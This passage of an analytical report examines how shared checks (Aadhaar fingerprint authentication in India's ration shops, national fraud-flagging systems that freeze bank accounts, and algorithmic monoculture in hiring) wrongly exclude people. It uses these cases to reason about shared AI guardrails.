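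The most doubtful assumption is that separate guardrails would fail independently. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes a failure at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 that produced more than 315,000 problem reports in the United States. Separate guardrails hosted there could have failed together. Using two suppliers does not always prevent disruption either. Wolfia's *Degraded AI features* (2026) reports that the software company's AI features were degraded for about 45 minutes in April 2026 because Microsoft's OpenAI service had a regional outage just as the company hit a usage limit on Claude.

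The number of people available to help also matters. Suppose a national call centre has enough staff to cover four services at a time. With 100 independent guardrails, it could cover almost every outage, leaving about 1.5 service-hours a year uncovered. With one shared guardrail, 96 services would have no cover for the 8.8 hours a year it is down, a total of about 841 service-hours. The call centre would therefore reverse the earlier result for the average, making independent guardrails the better option, because its staff can cover scattered failures but only a few of the services that fail together.

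An operator could get much of the benefit of both arrangements by running ten copies of the shared guardrail, each serving ten services. If every copy were available 99.9 percent of the time, the total loss each year would still be 876 service-hours, but two or more copies would be down together for only about 24 minutes. The copies would need separate data centres and traffic limits, and the operator would have to update them one at a time. Otherwise they could all fail together, as UPI's three sites did on 12 April.

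## Biometric checks and wrongly denied food rations

A check in a shared system can do harm even while every server is running, by wrongly turning away a small share of people each day. This is harder to notice than an outage, when all users lose the service together. The best evidence comes from India's food ration shops, where the government added a fingerprint check to stop fraud and researchers then measured who lost food.

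The shops belong to the Public Distribution System (PDS), which covers about 800 million people, according to the economists Drèze, Khera and Somanchi. The law entitles each member of an eligible household to 5 kilograms of heavily subsidised grain a month, which the household collects from a local dealer by showing its ration card. The grain sells for far more on the open market, so a dealer can profit by diverting it. By one estimate, 44 percent of the grain in the eastern state of Jharkhand did not reach its intended recipients in 2011-12. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) examines what happened when the state tried to stop the diversion.

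### What has to work at the counter

Jharkhand's dealers used to check a paper card with a photograph of the head of the household. Any member listed on the card could collect the grain, and in practice neighbours and friends sometimes did it for them. In August 2016 the state began giving dealers electronic machines that check fingerprints against Aadhaar. Muralidharan and colleagues describe the steps:

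1. The household links at least one member's Aadhaar number to its ration card, which officials call "seeding". It does this at a special camp or a government office, because the dealer cannot do it.
2. The dealer types in the card number, and the machine lists only the members with linked numbers. The dealer picks the one at the counter.
3. That person places a finger on the scanner.
4. The machine sends the print over the network for Aadhaar's usual yes or no.
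5. After a match, the machine displays how much grain is due, and the dealer records how much he hands over.

After three failed attempts, the customer can ask for a one-time code by text message, but someone without a phone can't receive it. About 81 percent of the shops worked this way. Another 15 percent had offline machines, which stored the fingerprints and uploaded them later without checking them on the spot. The rest switched between the two methods.

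Each visit depends on the link between the household's ID number and its ration card, the machine, the network, the fingerprint match and the central system's reply. If each worked 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 95.1 percent of visits would succeed (0.99⁵), and about one in 20 would fail even though every part looked reliable. In reality, some people fail far more often than others. A household whose number isn't linked fails on every visit, and a labourer with worn fingertips may fail on most.

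### How often the check fails

*Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (Singh and Chhatre, 2019) counts failures by ration card. During the first half of December 2017, people in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh tried to authenticate on 3.77 million cards, and authentication failed on 94,030 of them, or 2.5 percent. The rate was about twice as high in the districts of YSR Kadapa (5.2 percent) and Vizianagaram (5.1 percent).

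About 92 percent of the failures, or roughly 86,500 cards, were biometric mismatches. Other causes included invalid Aadhaar numbers and biometric data missing from the central database. A dirty scanner, a badly placed finger or a poor-quality print can cause a mismatch, but the UIDAI's error messages did not distinguish between these, so someone who failed repeatedly could not tell whether to wash their hands, try another finger or ask for a new enrolment. Singh and Chhatre recommend clearer messages and a compulsory test to find each person's most readable finger.

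More recent national figures are higher. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* reports that 6.5 percent of biometric checks for welfare, banking and public services fail, or 20.3 million of about 312 million a month. It contrasts this with the 98 to 99 percent accuracy that the UIDAI reports from controlled tests.

The article goes too far in treating those 20.3 million failures as people denied a service. A labourer who fails twice and succeeds on the third attempt adds two failures to the total but still gets the grain. The total is also doubtful, because 312 million checks a month is about 10 million a day, while the article elsewhere gives 96 million biometric checks a day. The smaller number may cover only some uses of Aadhaar. The 6.5 percent rate is only a rough guide to how often a single attempt fails.

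Even so, the same people seem to fail repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 6.5 percent chance of failing, only about one person in 3,600 would fail three times in a row. Andhra Pradesh's rate of one card in 40 is about 90 times higher. The comparison is crude because the figures come from different years and cover different services, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

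Policy Circle says that biometric failures cluster among farm workers, builders and domestic workers, whose fingerprints wear down. That is plausible, but according to the article nobody publishes failure rates by group, so we don't know how large the difference is.

### The Jharkhand experiment

Some people whose biometric check fails find another way to collect their food, so a failure rate does not measure how many lost it. To find out, Muralidharan and colleagues worked with Jharkhand's government to randomise the order in which sub-districts received the machines. Of 132 sub-districts, 87 received them early and 45 later. They designed the sample to represent 15.1 million beneficiaries in 3.3 million households.

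The researchers measured leakage, the gap between the grain the state sent out and what households received. They compared the government's records of grain sent to shops with interviews of about 3,800 households, which they surveyed up to four times.

In early 2017, in the areas still without machines, the state sent out grain and other goods worth 579 rupees per household each month, but households received only 463 rupees' worth, a leakage of about 20 percent. Most of the leakage came from the 15 percent of households that received nothing in a given month. At most 3 percent of the cards belonged to "ghosts", nonexistent households in whose names dealers could collect grain. Nearly all the others belonged to real families, most of whom wanted their grain.

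The fingerprint check therefore had little identity fraud to stop, and in its first months it neither saved the state money nor reduced leakage. The average household received about as much as before, but its cost of collecting rations, including travel and lost working time, rose by 7 rupees a month from a base of 41. Wasted trips doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 per household per month.

Some households did much worse than the average. The share receiving nothing in a month rose by 2.4 percentage points, equivalent to nearly 300,000 people across the districts that the sample represented. That estimate is only weakly statistically significant. The evidence is stronger for the 23 percent of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their card before the experiment. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points, and they lost an average of 49 rupees' worth of grain a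 month. They were also poorer and less educated than the households with linked cards.

Unlinked cards were a bigger problem than weak mobile networks, which many people had expected to do the most damage. Muralidharan and colleagues found that the effects were no worse in places with poor signals or where machines had to check fingerprints online. The state had also given dealers no effective way to override the machines.

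### Reconciling the grain

The check did give the state a new digital record of how much grain each dealer had handed out. In July 2017 the state began using that record to cut deliveries to dealers who should still have had grain in stock, a practice officials called reconciliation.

Suppose a shop receives 100 kilograms of grain a month and hands out 85. After eight months, the records show 120 kilograms in the storeroom, so the state sends nothing the following month and expects the dealer to serve everyone from that stock. If he has already sold that grain, he has nothing to give his customers.

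Something like this happened across Jharkhand. Shops that had received machines early had about eleven months of records, and the state held each of them responsible for an average of 7,715 kilograms of undistributed grain. For shops with only two months of records, the average was 3,346 kilograms. The table compares the effect of the fingerprint check alone with the first month of reconciliation in both groups. The money figures are per ration card per month.

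| | Fingerprint check alone | Reconciliation, shops with 11 months of records | Reconciliation, shops with 2 months of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value the state sent out | Up 12 rupees | Down 182 rupees | Down 92 rupees |
| Value households received | No clear change | Down 62 rupees | Down 20 rupees |
| Leakage | No clear change | Down 120 rupees | Down 72 rupees |
| Share receiving nothing | Up 2.4 points | Up 13 points | Up 4.3 points |

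Reconciliation reduced leakage, but in the areas with longer records, households bore about a third of the cut. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.2 to 1.7 million more people received nothing in July 2017. The range depends on when the districts outside the experiment got their machines. After adding the people who lost out from the fingerprint check alone, they conclude that 1.5 to 2 million people, or roughly one in ten to one in eight beneficiaries, lost access to their rations at some point.

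Dealers and cardholders complained, and the state suspended reconciliation after four months. It resumed reconciliation in August 2018, after the study had ended.

The evidence on reconciliation is weaker than the evidence on the fingerprint check because the state started reconciliation everywhere at once, leaving no area without it for comparison. The researchers instead compared each area with its own earlier trend. They also looked at sugar, salt and kerosene, which the same shops sold but the state did not reconcile. Supplies of those goods didn't fall in July, so it is hard to attribute the July drop in reconciled goods to some other event.

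### The deleted cards

While introducing the machines, Jharkhand also deleted ration cards that it called fake. In March 2017 the state's most senior official announced that cards not linked to Aadhaar would become void on 5 April. Drèze and colleagues report that the state later listed the cancellations among its major achievements, although its own counts ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million cards.

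Muralidharan and colleagues found that the state removed 144,161 ration cards in their study districts between October 2016 and May 2018. That was about 6 percent of the total and three times the proportion removed in the previous two years. The state deleted 36 percent of unlinked cards and 2 percent of linked ones. Of the 213 cards deleted in the researchers' sample, only 26 were fake, The Wire reports. The other 187, or 88 percent, belonged to real households.

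The researchers checked only whether the families existed, not whether they were eligible for rations. Drèze and colleagues accept that some may not have qualified, but argue that these would have been a small minority because most rural households in Jharkhand qualify.

A missing link was some evidence of fraud, since 12 percent of the deleted cards were fake, compared with at most 3 percent of all cards. It was still a very poor reason to delete a card, because fake cards are so rare that even if flagged cards are four times as likely as average to be fake, most of them belong to honest people. Harmful questions on a farm line are also rare, so a similar test for them would also flag mostly honest people.

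Drèze and colleagues say the state did not tell the families that it had cancelled their ration cards, or why. One was the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017. The state food minister confirmed that the government had cancelled the family's card because it was not linked to Aadhaar. According to The Wire, activists and neighbours said she had gone hungry, while the government attributed her death to malaria.

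### Technology or management?

The two groups of economists agree more than their public argument suggests. Drèze, Khera and colleagues surveyed 890 households in Jharkhand in June 2017 and concluded that the fingerprint check caused "pain without gain". In their reply to the critique, Muralidharan and colleagues say they do not disagree about the check on its own. They also do not dispute that most of the deleted cards belonged to real people.

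Drèze and colleagues call reconciliation a fiasco and argue that the measured drop in leakage was a temporary recovery of grain that dealers had kept in earlier months. They also object that short summaries of the study presented this result as though it came from the randomised experiment. Muralidharan and colleagues concede that they should have drawn that distinction but stand by the finding, pointing out that deliveries fell furthest in the areas that had randomly received machines early, where dealers had larger stocks on paper. Dealers in those areas had also expected the bribe for a shop licence to fall by 72 percent, which suggests they foresaw smaller profits from diverting grain.

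The choice of period affects how good the policy looks. Households in the early areas bore 34 percent of the cut in deliveries in the first month and 49 percent over all four months. Muralidharan and colleagues prefer the first month because the state enforced its own rules less and less after that. Drèze and colleagues think the longer period gives a fairer picture of what people went through.

Both accounts can be largely right. Leakage probably fell in July 2017, because some dealers gave households grain they would otherwise have sold. But a dealer can return an old stockpile only once, so we can't estimate what a permanent policy would save from a few weeks of results.

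Researchers disagree about whether the technology or its managers caused the harm, and this is the dispute that matters most for other shared systems. Muralidharan and colleagues blame the managers. They estimate that if the state had ignored every dealer's old stocks when reconciliation began, it would still have reduced leakage without significant harm to households. Drèze and colleagues consider this estimate very speculative.

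Muralidharan and colleagues also compare Jharkhand with their earlier study of biometric smartcards for paying pensions and public-works wages in Andhra Pradesh. That state introduced the cards over several years and let officials pay people by hand when the check failed. Even after two years, fewer than half of all payments went through the biometric check. Leakage fell, and the savings went to the recipients. In surveys, 93 percent of respondents in Andhra Pradesh viewed the reform favourably, compared with 44 percent in Jharkhand. The researchers attribute the difference to political priorities, since Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service and Jharkhand wanted to save money.

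Drèze and colleagues instead conclude from the same comparison that smartcards are simpler and more reliable for ration shops, and that reconciliation needs complete records but not Aadhaar. Researchers who disagree with them accept that reconciliation does not require a live connection to a central database, but see other uses for one, such as letting migrant workers collect rations away from home.

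Most of the measured harm does seem to have come from management. Reconciliation accounts for the great majority of the people who lost rations, and the fingerprint scanners did not require the state to count eleven months of old stock. But the effects of management and of the scanners are hard to separate at the ration shop. Drèze and colleagues give the example of Olasi, a widow living alone whose fingerprints do not scan. Before reconciliation, her dealer gave her rice anyway, because he lost nothing by doing so. Afterwards, the state treated any rice he handed over without a matching fingerprint as rice he still had and would deduct it from his next delivery, which gave him a reason to refuse her.

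The shared record also made such a large mistake possible. With paper ledgers, Jharkhand had no timely figures on what each shop handed out, so it could not have used them to cut deliveries to every shop. The operator of a shared guardrail would have similar power. If it began requiring an extra proof of identity for subsidy claims, every department that used the guardrail would start refusing people who lacked it, perhaps on the same day. Jharkhand had introduced its machines in stages, which gave it a chance to find problems early, but it then applied reconciliation to the whole state in one month.

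### The 2026 deactivations

India has since made Aadhaar checks a more regular condition of keeping a ration card. A 2025 amendment order requires cardholders to complete e-KYC, an electronic identity check, every five years and provides for disabling unused cards, according to SCC Online's *Mandatory e-KYC for Ration cards every 5 Years*.

In September 2026 the central government decided to disable 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards from October and give the holders three months to reactivate them through e-KYC (Hindustan Times, *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October*, 2026). That is 7.7 percent of the 205.8 million active cards in July (Kashmir Life, *Jammu Kashmir Has 16.58 Lakh Active Ration Cards*, 2026). If the disabled cards cover as many people as the average card, the decision affects roughly 60 million people.

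A ration card becomes inactive if nobody collects rations on it for six months. Kerala Kaumudi's *17.85 lakh ration cardholders in Kerala may stop receiving food grains* reports that the government wants to identify people who obtained a card mainly to qualify for other schemes, such as the health insurance programme Ayushman Bharat. The deactivation is temporary at this stage, and people who never wanted the grain lose no food.

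The rule treats people who do not collect their rations as not needing them. Muralidharan and colleagues found that in Jharkhand in 2017, only 1 percent of households that had never collected their grain said they did not need it. The rest had tried and failed, or had not tried because they expected to fail. Jharkhand is poorer than much of India, and by 2026 nearly every card there had an Aadhaar link, so the national share of unwanted cards is surely higher now. But some of the 15.8 million cards probably belong to people whom the fingerprint check had already turned away, and they may have to pass another such check to get their cards back.

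Odisha, a state bordering Jharkhand, used similar reasoning in June 2025. Its food minister planned to suspend the rice quota of 2.06 million people who had not completed e-KYC, so that all "genuine beneficiaries" would come to the shops, according to The Week's *Odisha to suspend ration cards of 20.58 lakh people* (2025). A healthy adult who had ignored the deadline might well come, but someone bedridden or working in another state might not, and officials would then take their absence as evidence that they were not a genuine beneficiary.

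A home visit could distinguish these people from those who don't want the grain. Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat cancels 6.34 lakh ration cards in six years* (2025) describes a central guideline that gives officials three months to verify the holders of inactive cards door to door. Checking 15.8 million cards in that time would require about 175,000 visits a day. Kerala was already short of time in October 2026, when it asked the central government to extend its e-KYC deadline, according to Hindustan Times' *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC* (2026).

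Many people receive grain they are not entitled to, a problem economists call inclusion error. PRS Legislative Research's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* cites estimates that it rose from 29 percent to 37 percent between 2004-05 and 2011-12. A newer government assessment found that 13.2 percent of recipients were ineligible, including people with cars and air conditioners, according to the Gujarati-language Akila News (2026). That would be about 103 million of the roughly 780 million people receiving free grain. The Telugu-language Andhra Jyothy (2026) reports that the government is preparing to remove ineligible recipients nationwide.

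Neither automated test is good at finding these people. A fingerprint check confirms identity, and a car owner's print matches as well as anyone else's. The inactivity rule misses them too, because they collect their grain every month. Finding them requires information about income and property. A shared AI guardrail could fail in the same way if it demanded stronger proof of identity to stop false subsidy claims, when most of those claims came from real farmers who exaggerated their losses.

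The fingerprint requirement is spreading to other benefits. Burt (2026) reports in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* that from 1 October 2026, households need Aadhaar biometric authentication to get subsidised refills of cooking gas. If no fallback works, a household could lose both its grain and its gas subsidy because of the same unreadable fingerprint.

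### Denials missing from the record

The central government has reported little evidence of wrongful denials. According to the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution, states removed about 58.7 million ration cards between 2013 and 2024 with the help of digitisation and Aadhaar. Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* (2025) reports 24.9 million deletions from 2020 to 2025, peaking at 6.4 million in 2022. In December 2025, the minister responsible told parliament that states had reported no cancellations "solely due to failure to complete e-KYC or Aadhaar authentication" and that the ministry had received no complaints of wrongful cancellation (The Wire, 2025).

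The minister's statement may be accurate but uninformative. The same answer lists "e-KYC mismatches" among the main reasons for cancelling cards, and a state that recorded a mismatch as a sign of ineligibility would have no authentication failure to report. States decide which cards to cancel, and the ministry relies on their reports. A family that doesn't know why its card stopped working is also unlikely to complain to a ministry in Delhi. Muralidharan and colleagues note that the PDS has formal complaint procedures but that people rarely use them.

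Policy Circle cites an estimate that 30 million cards disappeared because of linking errors, such as different spellings of a name. It gives no source for the figure, and the official categories are too broad to confirm or refute it.

The design of the system makes denials easy to miss. Several kinds of failure leave misleading entries in the central record, or none:

| What happens to the household | What the central record contains |
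|---|---|
| No member has a linked number, so the dealer has nobody to select | No fingerprint failure, because nobody could scan a finger |
| A grandmother's print fails three times and she goes home | Three failed checks, but not whether she ever got her grain |
| A customer scans her finger for 20 kilograms and receives 15 | A successful delivery of 20 kilograms |
| The family gives up after several wasted trips | An inactive card |
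| The state deletes a real family's card | One fewer "fake" card and lower spending |

Dealers in Jharkhand most often cheated by handing over less than the full ration. These transactions passed the biometric check as valid because the customers themselves signed for more grain than they received. Even honest customers had a reason to go along with the dealer, since under reconciliation the next month's delivery depended on how much they had signed for.

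Deleting unlinked cards also improves the Aadhaar linking rate. If 95 of 100 cards are linked and the state deletes the other five, the rate rises to 100 percent without anyone linking a card. Jharkhand's rate had risen above 99 percent by May 2018. Much of that increase came from a serious effort to link people's cards, but the deletions must have helped.

A shared guardrail's records could mislead its operator in similar ways. If the guardrail wrongly blocked a farmer's subsidy claim as fraudulent, the dashboard would probably count the unpaid subsidy as money saved by preventing fraud. If the farmer then gave up, the operator would see an inactive user and no complaint. As the guardrail wrongly discouraged more people, fewer would remain to use the system or complain about it.

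Operators can find these people only by looking outside their own logs. Muralidharan and colleagues found them by visiting households, and they recommend that governments keep checking by telephone while a reform is under way. The samples need not be large. If the 213 deleted cards are treated as a simple random sample, they are enough to estimate that between about 83 and 92 percent of deleted cards belonged to real households. The operator of a national guardrail could phone a few hundred people a month whose claims it had blocked, along with some who had started a claim but never finished it.

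## Shared fraud controls and wrongly frozen accounts

Fraud controls are the closest existing parallel to a shared AI guardrail, since they score payments and accounts much as a classifier scores text. Indian banks and payment apps now use several such controls provided by central bodies. Sharing them makes sense because stolen money can pass through several banks within minutes, and a bank that watches only its own accounts sees only part of the money's path.

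### Who flags and who acts

The Department of Telecommunications launched the Financial Fraud Risk Indicator (FRI) in May 2025 to rate suspicious phone numbers as medium, high or very high risk. The ratings draw on reports from the public, complaints to the national cybercrime portal, and information from telecom companies and banks, according to Governance Now's *₹5,000 crore saved from suspected financial fraud* (2026). When a customer starts a payment, the bank or app can check the number's rating in a fraction of a second. It can then choose whether to show a warning, delay the payment or decline it (Department of Telecommunications, 2026).

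MuleHunter.AI is a model that looks for mule accounts, which criminals use to receive stolen money and pass it on. An arm of India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, built it, and banks add it to their own systems. EaseMoney reports that the Reserve Bank's governor has said the model detects about 20,000 mule accounts a month.

When a victim files a complaint on the cybercrime portal, software run by the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre traces the stolen money from account to account and sends each bank the amount to hold. The centre also shares a Suspect Registry with banks. By 30 June 2026, the registry contained about 3.2 million suspected mule accounts that had received money directly from victims, and 3 million other entries from banks, according to figures a minister gave parliament (NDTV).

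The Reserve Bank plans to bring much of this together in a Digital Payment Intelligence Platform. According to caalley's *DPIP* (2025), the first phase is a registry of suspicious parties that combines data from telecom companies and the cybercrime centre. The second phase would use AI to score the risk of payments. FinTech BizNews' *Development Of AI, ML Based Risk-Scoring Platform To Be Over By ’26-27* reports that the Reserve Bank was still building it and expected to finish during 2026-27.

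Official accounts describe detection in much more detail than correction, so the entries marked "probably" are inferred from who holds the data.

| System | Who issues the flag | Who acts on it | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI | The telecom department | Banks, payment apps, insurers and others | Probably only the department, though a bank can disregard the rating |
| MuleHunter.AI | A bank's own copy of the model | The same bank | Probably the same bank |
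| Suspect Registry | Banks and the cybercrime centre | Every participating bank | Probably the centre |
| Cybercrime portal | Police, using automatic tracing | Each bank holding some of the traced money | Police or a court, or the bank after 90 days in some small cases |

Officials credit these systems with large savings. Financial institutions using the FRI had prevented 50.4 billion rupees of suspected fraud by August 2026, up from 1.4 billion a year earlier. By the end of June 2026, banks had declined 257 billion rupees of transactions because of the Suspect Registry. The portal had saved 112 billion rupees across 3.28 million complaints, or about 34,000 rupees per complaint. These totals can't safely be added because the same payment may appear in more than one.

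### How one flag spreads

Suppose a trader who sells seed potatoes takes over a phone number that a scammer used until last year. People had reported the number, and it still has a very high risk rating. A farmer tries to pay her 8,000 rupees through two different apps, and both decline the payment. His bank's app then shows him a warning, and he gives up. The three companies made their decisions separately, but they all relied on the same rating.

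The trader's bank notices the blocked payments and reports her account to the Suspect Registry. Other banks then decline payments to that account, even from customers who don't have her phone number. She applies for an account at another bank, which also checks her number and turns her down. The telecom department is extending the ratings to insurers and pension bodies, so her insurer could also treat her as a suspect when she claims on her crop insurance.

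By now the telecom department, her bank and the cybercrime centre all have records against her. All three records come from one old phone number, though they look like separate evidence. The FRI also takes in information from banks and the portal, so the department could mistake the bank's report for new evidence and keep the rating high. A combined platform could repeat this mistake faster, but it could also fix it faster if it recorded where each flag came from and withdrew every flag that depended on a mistaken one.

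The trader's bank can let payments through again, but it can't change the rating that everyone else sees. To change it, she would have to find out that her number was the problem and then persuade the department. The official release on the FRI tells people to take payment warnings seriously but mentions no way to contest a rating.

The trader is invented, and nobody has published how often something like this happens. Her case does show that letting each service choose its own response to a shared score protects her only if some banks choose differently. It also suggests a limit on what AI guardrails should share. A shared list of suspicious users would carry suspicion of a farmer from one service to the next, while scoring each message separately would not.

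### Freezes along the money trail

Most of the evidence of wrongful freezes comes from the cybercrime portal. Banks restrict accounts with a lien, which holds a particular sum, or a debit freeze, which stops all withdrawals.

Kushwaha (2026), in *Problem With CFCFRMS*, describes a client of his law practice, an architecture firm in Kochi that found 1.35 million rupees on hold in two accounts. Police in Mumbai were handling a complaint from a man in Gujarat. The software had traced his money to the ninth and tenth layers of transfers, where it marked an advance from a genuine client and a transfer from the firm's own account. The bank would not show the firm the order for the hold, and the police did not answer the firm's calls or emails.

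Tracing becomes less reliable with each transfer because criminals also spend money. Suppose the first account belongs to a mule, and at each later transfer a fifth of the criminals' remaining money goes to honest people who sold them something. Honest people would hold 20 percent of the money at the second layer and about 87 percent by the tenth (1 − 0.8⁹). The one-fifth figure is invented, but the honest share would grow with each transfer at any steady rate of spending. The Suspect Registry's mule accounts all come from the first layer, so a registry listing is probably more reliable than a hold at layer ten.

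Courts have described some extreme cases. In Rajasthan, banks froze whole accounts over disputed sums that were sometimes below 100 rupees (Thyagarajan, *Rajasthan High Court lays down rules to prevent indiscriminate freezing*). In Madhya Pradesh, accounts holding 25 million rupees were frozen over 980 rupees under suspicion (Pahwa, 2026, *MP High Court Issues Guidelines Against Mechanical Freezing Of Entire Bank Accounts*). In another case there, cryptocurrency traders lost access to accounts at two banks after messages from seven police cyber cells (Indian Kanoon).

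In a case involving the jeweller Malabar Gold, whose banks had marked 13.7 million rupees as disputed, the Delhi High Court held that a customer's suspected offence does not by itself justify freezing the seller's accounts. Such cases probably over-represent businesses, since street vendors can rarely afford to petition a high court.

The courts broadly agree that police should normally hold only the disputed sum, but they disagree about who must approve a freeze. The Delhi court requires a magistrate's order for a debit freeze, according to SCC Online (2026). LiveLaw reports that Karnataka's high court lets police impose one during an investigation without prior approval because stolen money moves quickly. Telangana's high court takes a middle position, rejecting indefinite freezes based merely on portal alerts and informal messages (Tangri (2026), *Money In Bank Account Is Property Of Account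 Holder*).

### New rules on releasing money

On 2 January 2026 the Home Ministry issued a procedure under which banks normally hold only the disputed sum and freeze the whole account only in exceptional cases. An account holder can complain to a district police officer, and the complaint goes to a more senior officer if nobody responds within 15 days. For frauds below 50,000 rupees, banks should lift the hold after 90 days unless a court has ordered otherwise. An online system for these complaints began working in April, according to IMPRI.

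Kushwaha considers the procedure a real improvement but finds large gaps in it. It is not legally binding, and banks still do not have to warn customers before placing a hold. Holds on larger sums have no comparable time limit, so the Kochi firm could wait for years. The procedure also does little for someone in one state whose money is held because of a complaint in another.

Court orders later in the year suggest that compliance was uneven. In August the Allahabad High Court was still directing banks to follow the procedure (Upadhyay, 2026, *Allahabad High Court Directs Banks To Follow MHA SOP For Frozen Accounts*). The same month, the Supreme Court told states to put the complaints system into operation and gave the Reserve Bank four weeks to write a procedure for mule accounts (The Hitavada, 2026, *SC issues directions against cyber scams*). In November the Allahabad court asked the central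 government to find a solution to the indefinite freezing of accounts belonging to people whose details criminals had misused (Upadhyay, 2026, *Allahabad High Court Asks Centre To Find Solution To Indefinite Freezing*).

On 30 November the Supreme Court ordered banks to release frozen money to fraud victims within 48 hours of a refund order, according to Hindustan Times' *Digital fraud* (2026). That should help victims, but it doesn't help a shopkeeper who innocently received some of the stolen money, and it could hurt the shopkeeper if the police are wrong about whose money it is.

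A ruling in Madhya Pradesh protects both sides better. The court unfroze the account but had the disputed sum placed in a separate fixed deposit until a magistrate decided the case. It wanted that decision within three months (SCC Online, 2026).

### Thailand's mule-account freezes

Thailand had a similar failure over a few days in September 2025. Police and banks had begun tracing money beyond mule accounts to the accounts that received transfers from them, according to The Nation Thailand's *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (2025). They were flagging about 10,000 accounts a week. Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025) reports that many of these accounts belonged to shop owners and street vendors, and that people queued at cash machines to empty their accounts. One account was frozen twice over a transfer of 860 baht, according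 to Thai Newsroom (2025).

The freezes also affected people whose accounts still worked. Some vendors stopped accepting digital payments, and in January 2026 the Bank of Thailand attributed unusually high withdrawals in September 2025 to fear of account freezes (Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026)). A shared guardrail that wrongly blocked thousands of farmers could likewise drive away many others who had only heard about the blocks.

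Account holders could call a national hotline, and a police technology crime unit ordered accounts unfrozen, according to The Star's *Thailand's Digital Economy and Society Ministry explains money trail suspension* (2025). At first, officials immediately unfroze only 11 accounts out of 100 hotline complaints because they could not verify the rest quickly enough, according to Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing to ease impact*.

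Within days, banks promised to hold only the suspicious amount and to release innocent people's money in four hours to one working day, instead of three to seven days (The Nation Thailand's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025)). These times are pledges rather than measured results. Thailand changed its rules much faster than India did, probably because so many people complained on the same weekend and one national unit could unlock accounts anywhere. Indian account holders found the problem one at a time and often had to deal with police in another state.

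### Why nobody can calculate the error rate

For payments, the calculation would be simple:

false-refusal rate = honest payments blocked ÷ all honest payments checked

India publishes neither number. The FRI's savings figure comes from the institutions' own reports of declined payments and warnings. If each company reports the payments it blocked, the farmer's two failed attempts to pay the trader would add 16,000 rupees to the fraud "prevented", although he owed her only 8,000 and nobody was committing fraud. The Kochi firm's 1.35 million rupees may also be included in the portal's savings figure. Wrongful denials can look like successes in these figures, as they could with Jharkhand's deleted ration cards.

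Trends in the totals also don't show whether banks are blocking more honest customers. The Suspect Registry had led banks to decline 95 billion rupees of transactions by the end of January 2026, according to News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026). Over the next five months, they declined another 162 billion, while the list of mule accounts grew by only about a fifth. The increase could have come from more banks connecting to the registry, criminals repeatedly retrying, or banks blocking more honest customers, and the published figures would look the same in each case.

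The one published performance figure is hard to interpret. Moneycontrol reports that a Reserve Bank official said Canara Bank had reached 95 percent accuracy in detecting mule accounts. Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts, of which 500 are mules. If 95 percent of the accounts it flags are mules, catching 475 mules would also mean flagging 25 honest accounts. If the model instead correctly classifies 95 percent of mule accounts and 95 percent of honest accounts, it would still catch 475 mules but would flag 4,975 honest accounts.

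The Reserve Bank has refused to disclose how many accounts MuleHunter.AI has identified or how many of those banks have acted on. It argued that it holds the information in trust for the banks and that disclosure could harm their competitive interests, according to Mahiti Adhikar (2025). But a national total would reveal little about any one bank, and the governor has already given a monthly figure for detections.

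Thailand's figure of 11 out of 100 covers only people who complained, and it reflects how fast officials could check them, so it is not an error rate. Some of the other 89 were probably innocent too, and guilty account holders had less reason to complain than innocent ones.

To calculate an error rate, India would need to publish the number of payments checked and blocked at each risk level, and investigate a random sample of the blocked ones, including those nobody complained about. It would also need separate figures for accounts, because one wrongful freeze can stop hundreds of payments. The online complaints system could supply a first estimate much sooner. If the Home Ministry published how many holds people had contested, how many the police had lifted and how long each had lasted, those figures would establish a minimum number of wrongful freezes.

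## Does one guardrail fail the same people everywhere?

The seed trader's refusals all came from one mistaken flag. A shared guardrail could also refuse the same person repeatedly without keeping a list of suspects, if something about the person's speech or circumstances triggers it every time. Researchers have debated this risk mostly through the example of job applications, and they disagree about whether one shared algorithm shuts out more people than many different algorithms would.

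### From one employer to all of them

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms hire in random order. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's runner-up. If they rank separately, the second firm may spot someone excellent whom the first firm placed fifth. The paper proves that, under two conditions that common ranking models meet, each firm can be better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though the two people hired are worse on average than if both firms had ignored it.

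The size of this loss is in doubt. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit for it in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. The theorem matters little for guardrails because advice lines don't compete for callers as employers compete for workers. After one line answers a question about potato blight, another can still answer it. Kleinberg and Raghavan treat the danger that a person is "locked out of the market" because one algorithm rates them poorly as a separate concern.

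*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) takes up that concern. Creel and Hellman imagine a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The rule is foolish, but in their view it doesn't wrong the applicants, who can apply elsewhere. Algorithms can learn equally foolish rules from accidents in their training data. One system for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise the word PORTABLE, because the ambulance scanner stamped it on images and patients who arrived by ambulance were more likely to have the disease. If every employer used a model with the same quirk, the same qualified person would be rejected for every job. Creel and Hellman argue that the wrong lies in this repeated rejection, which needs a justification that a quirk can't provide.

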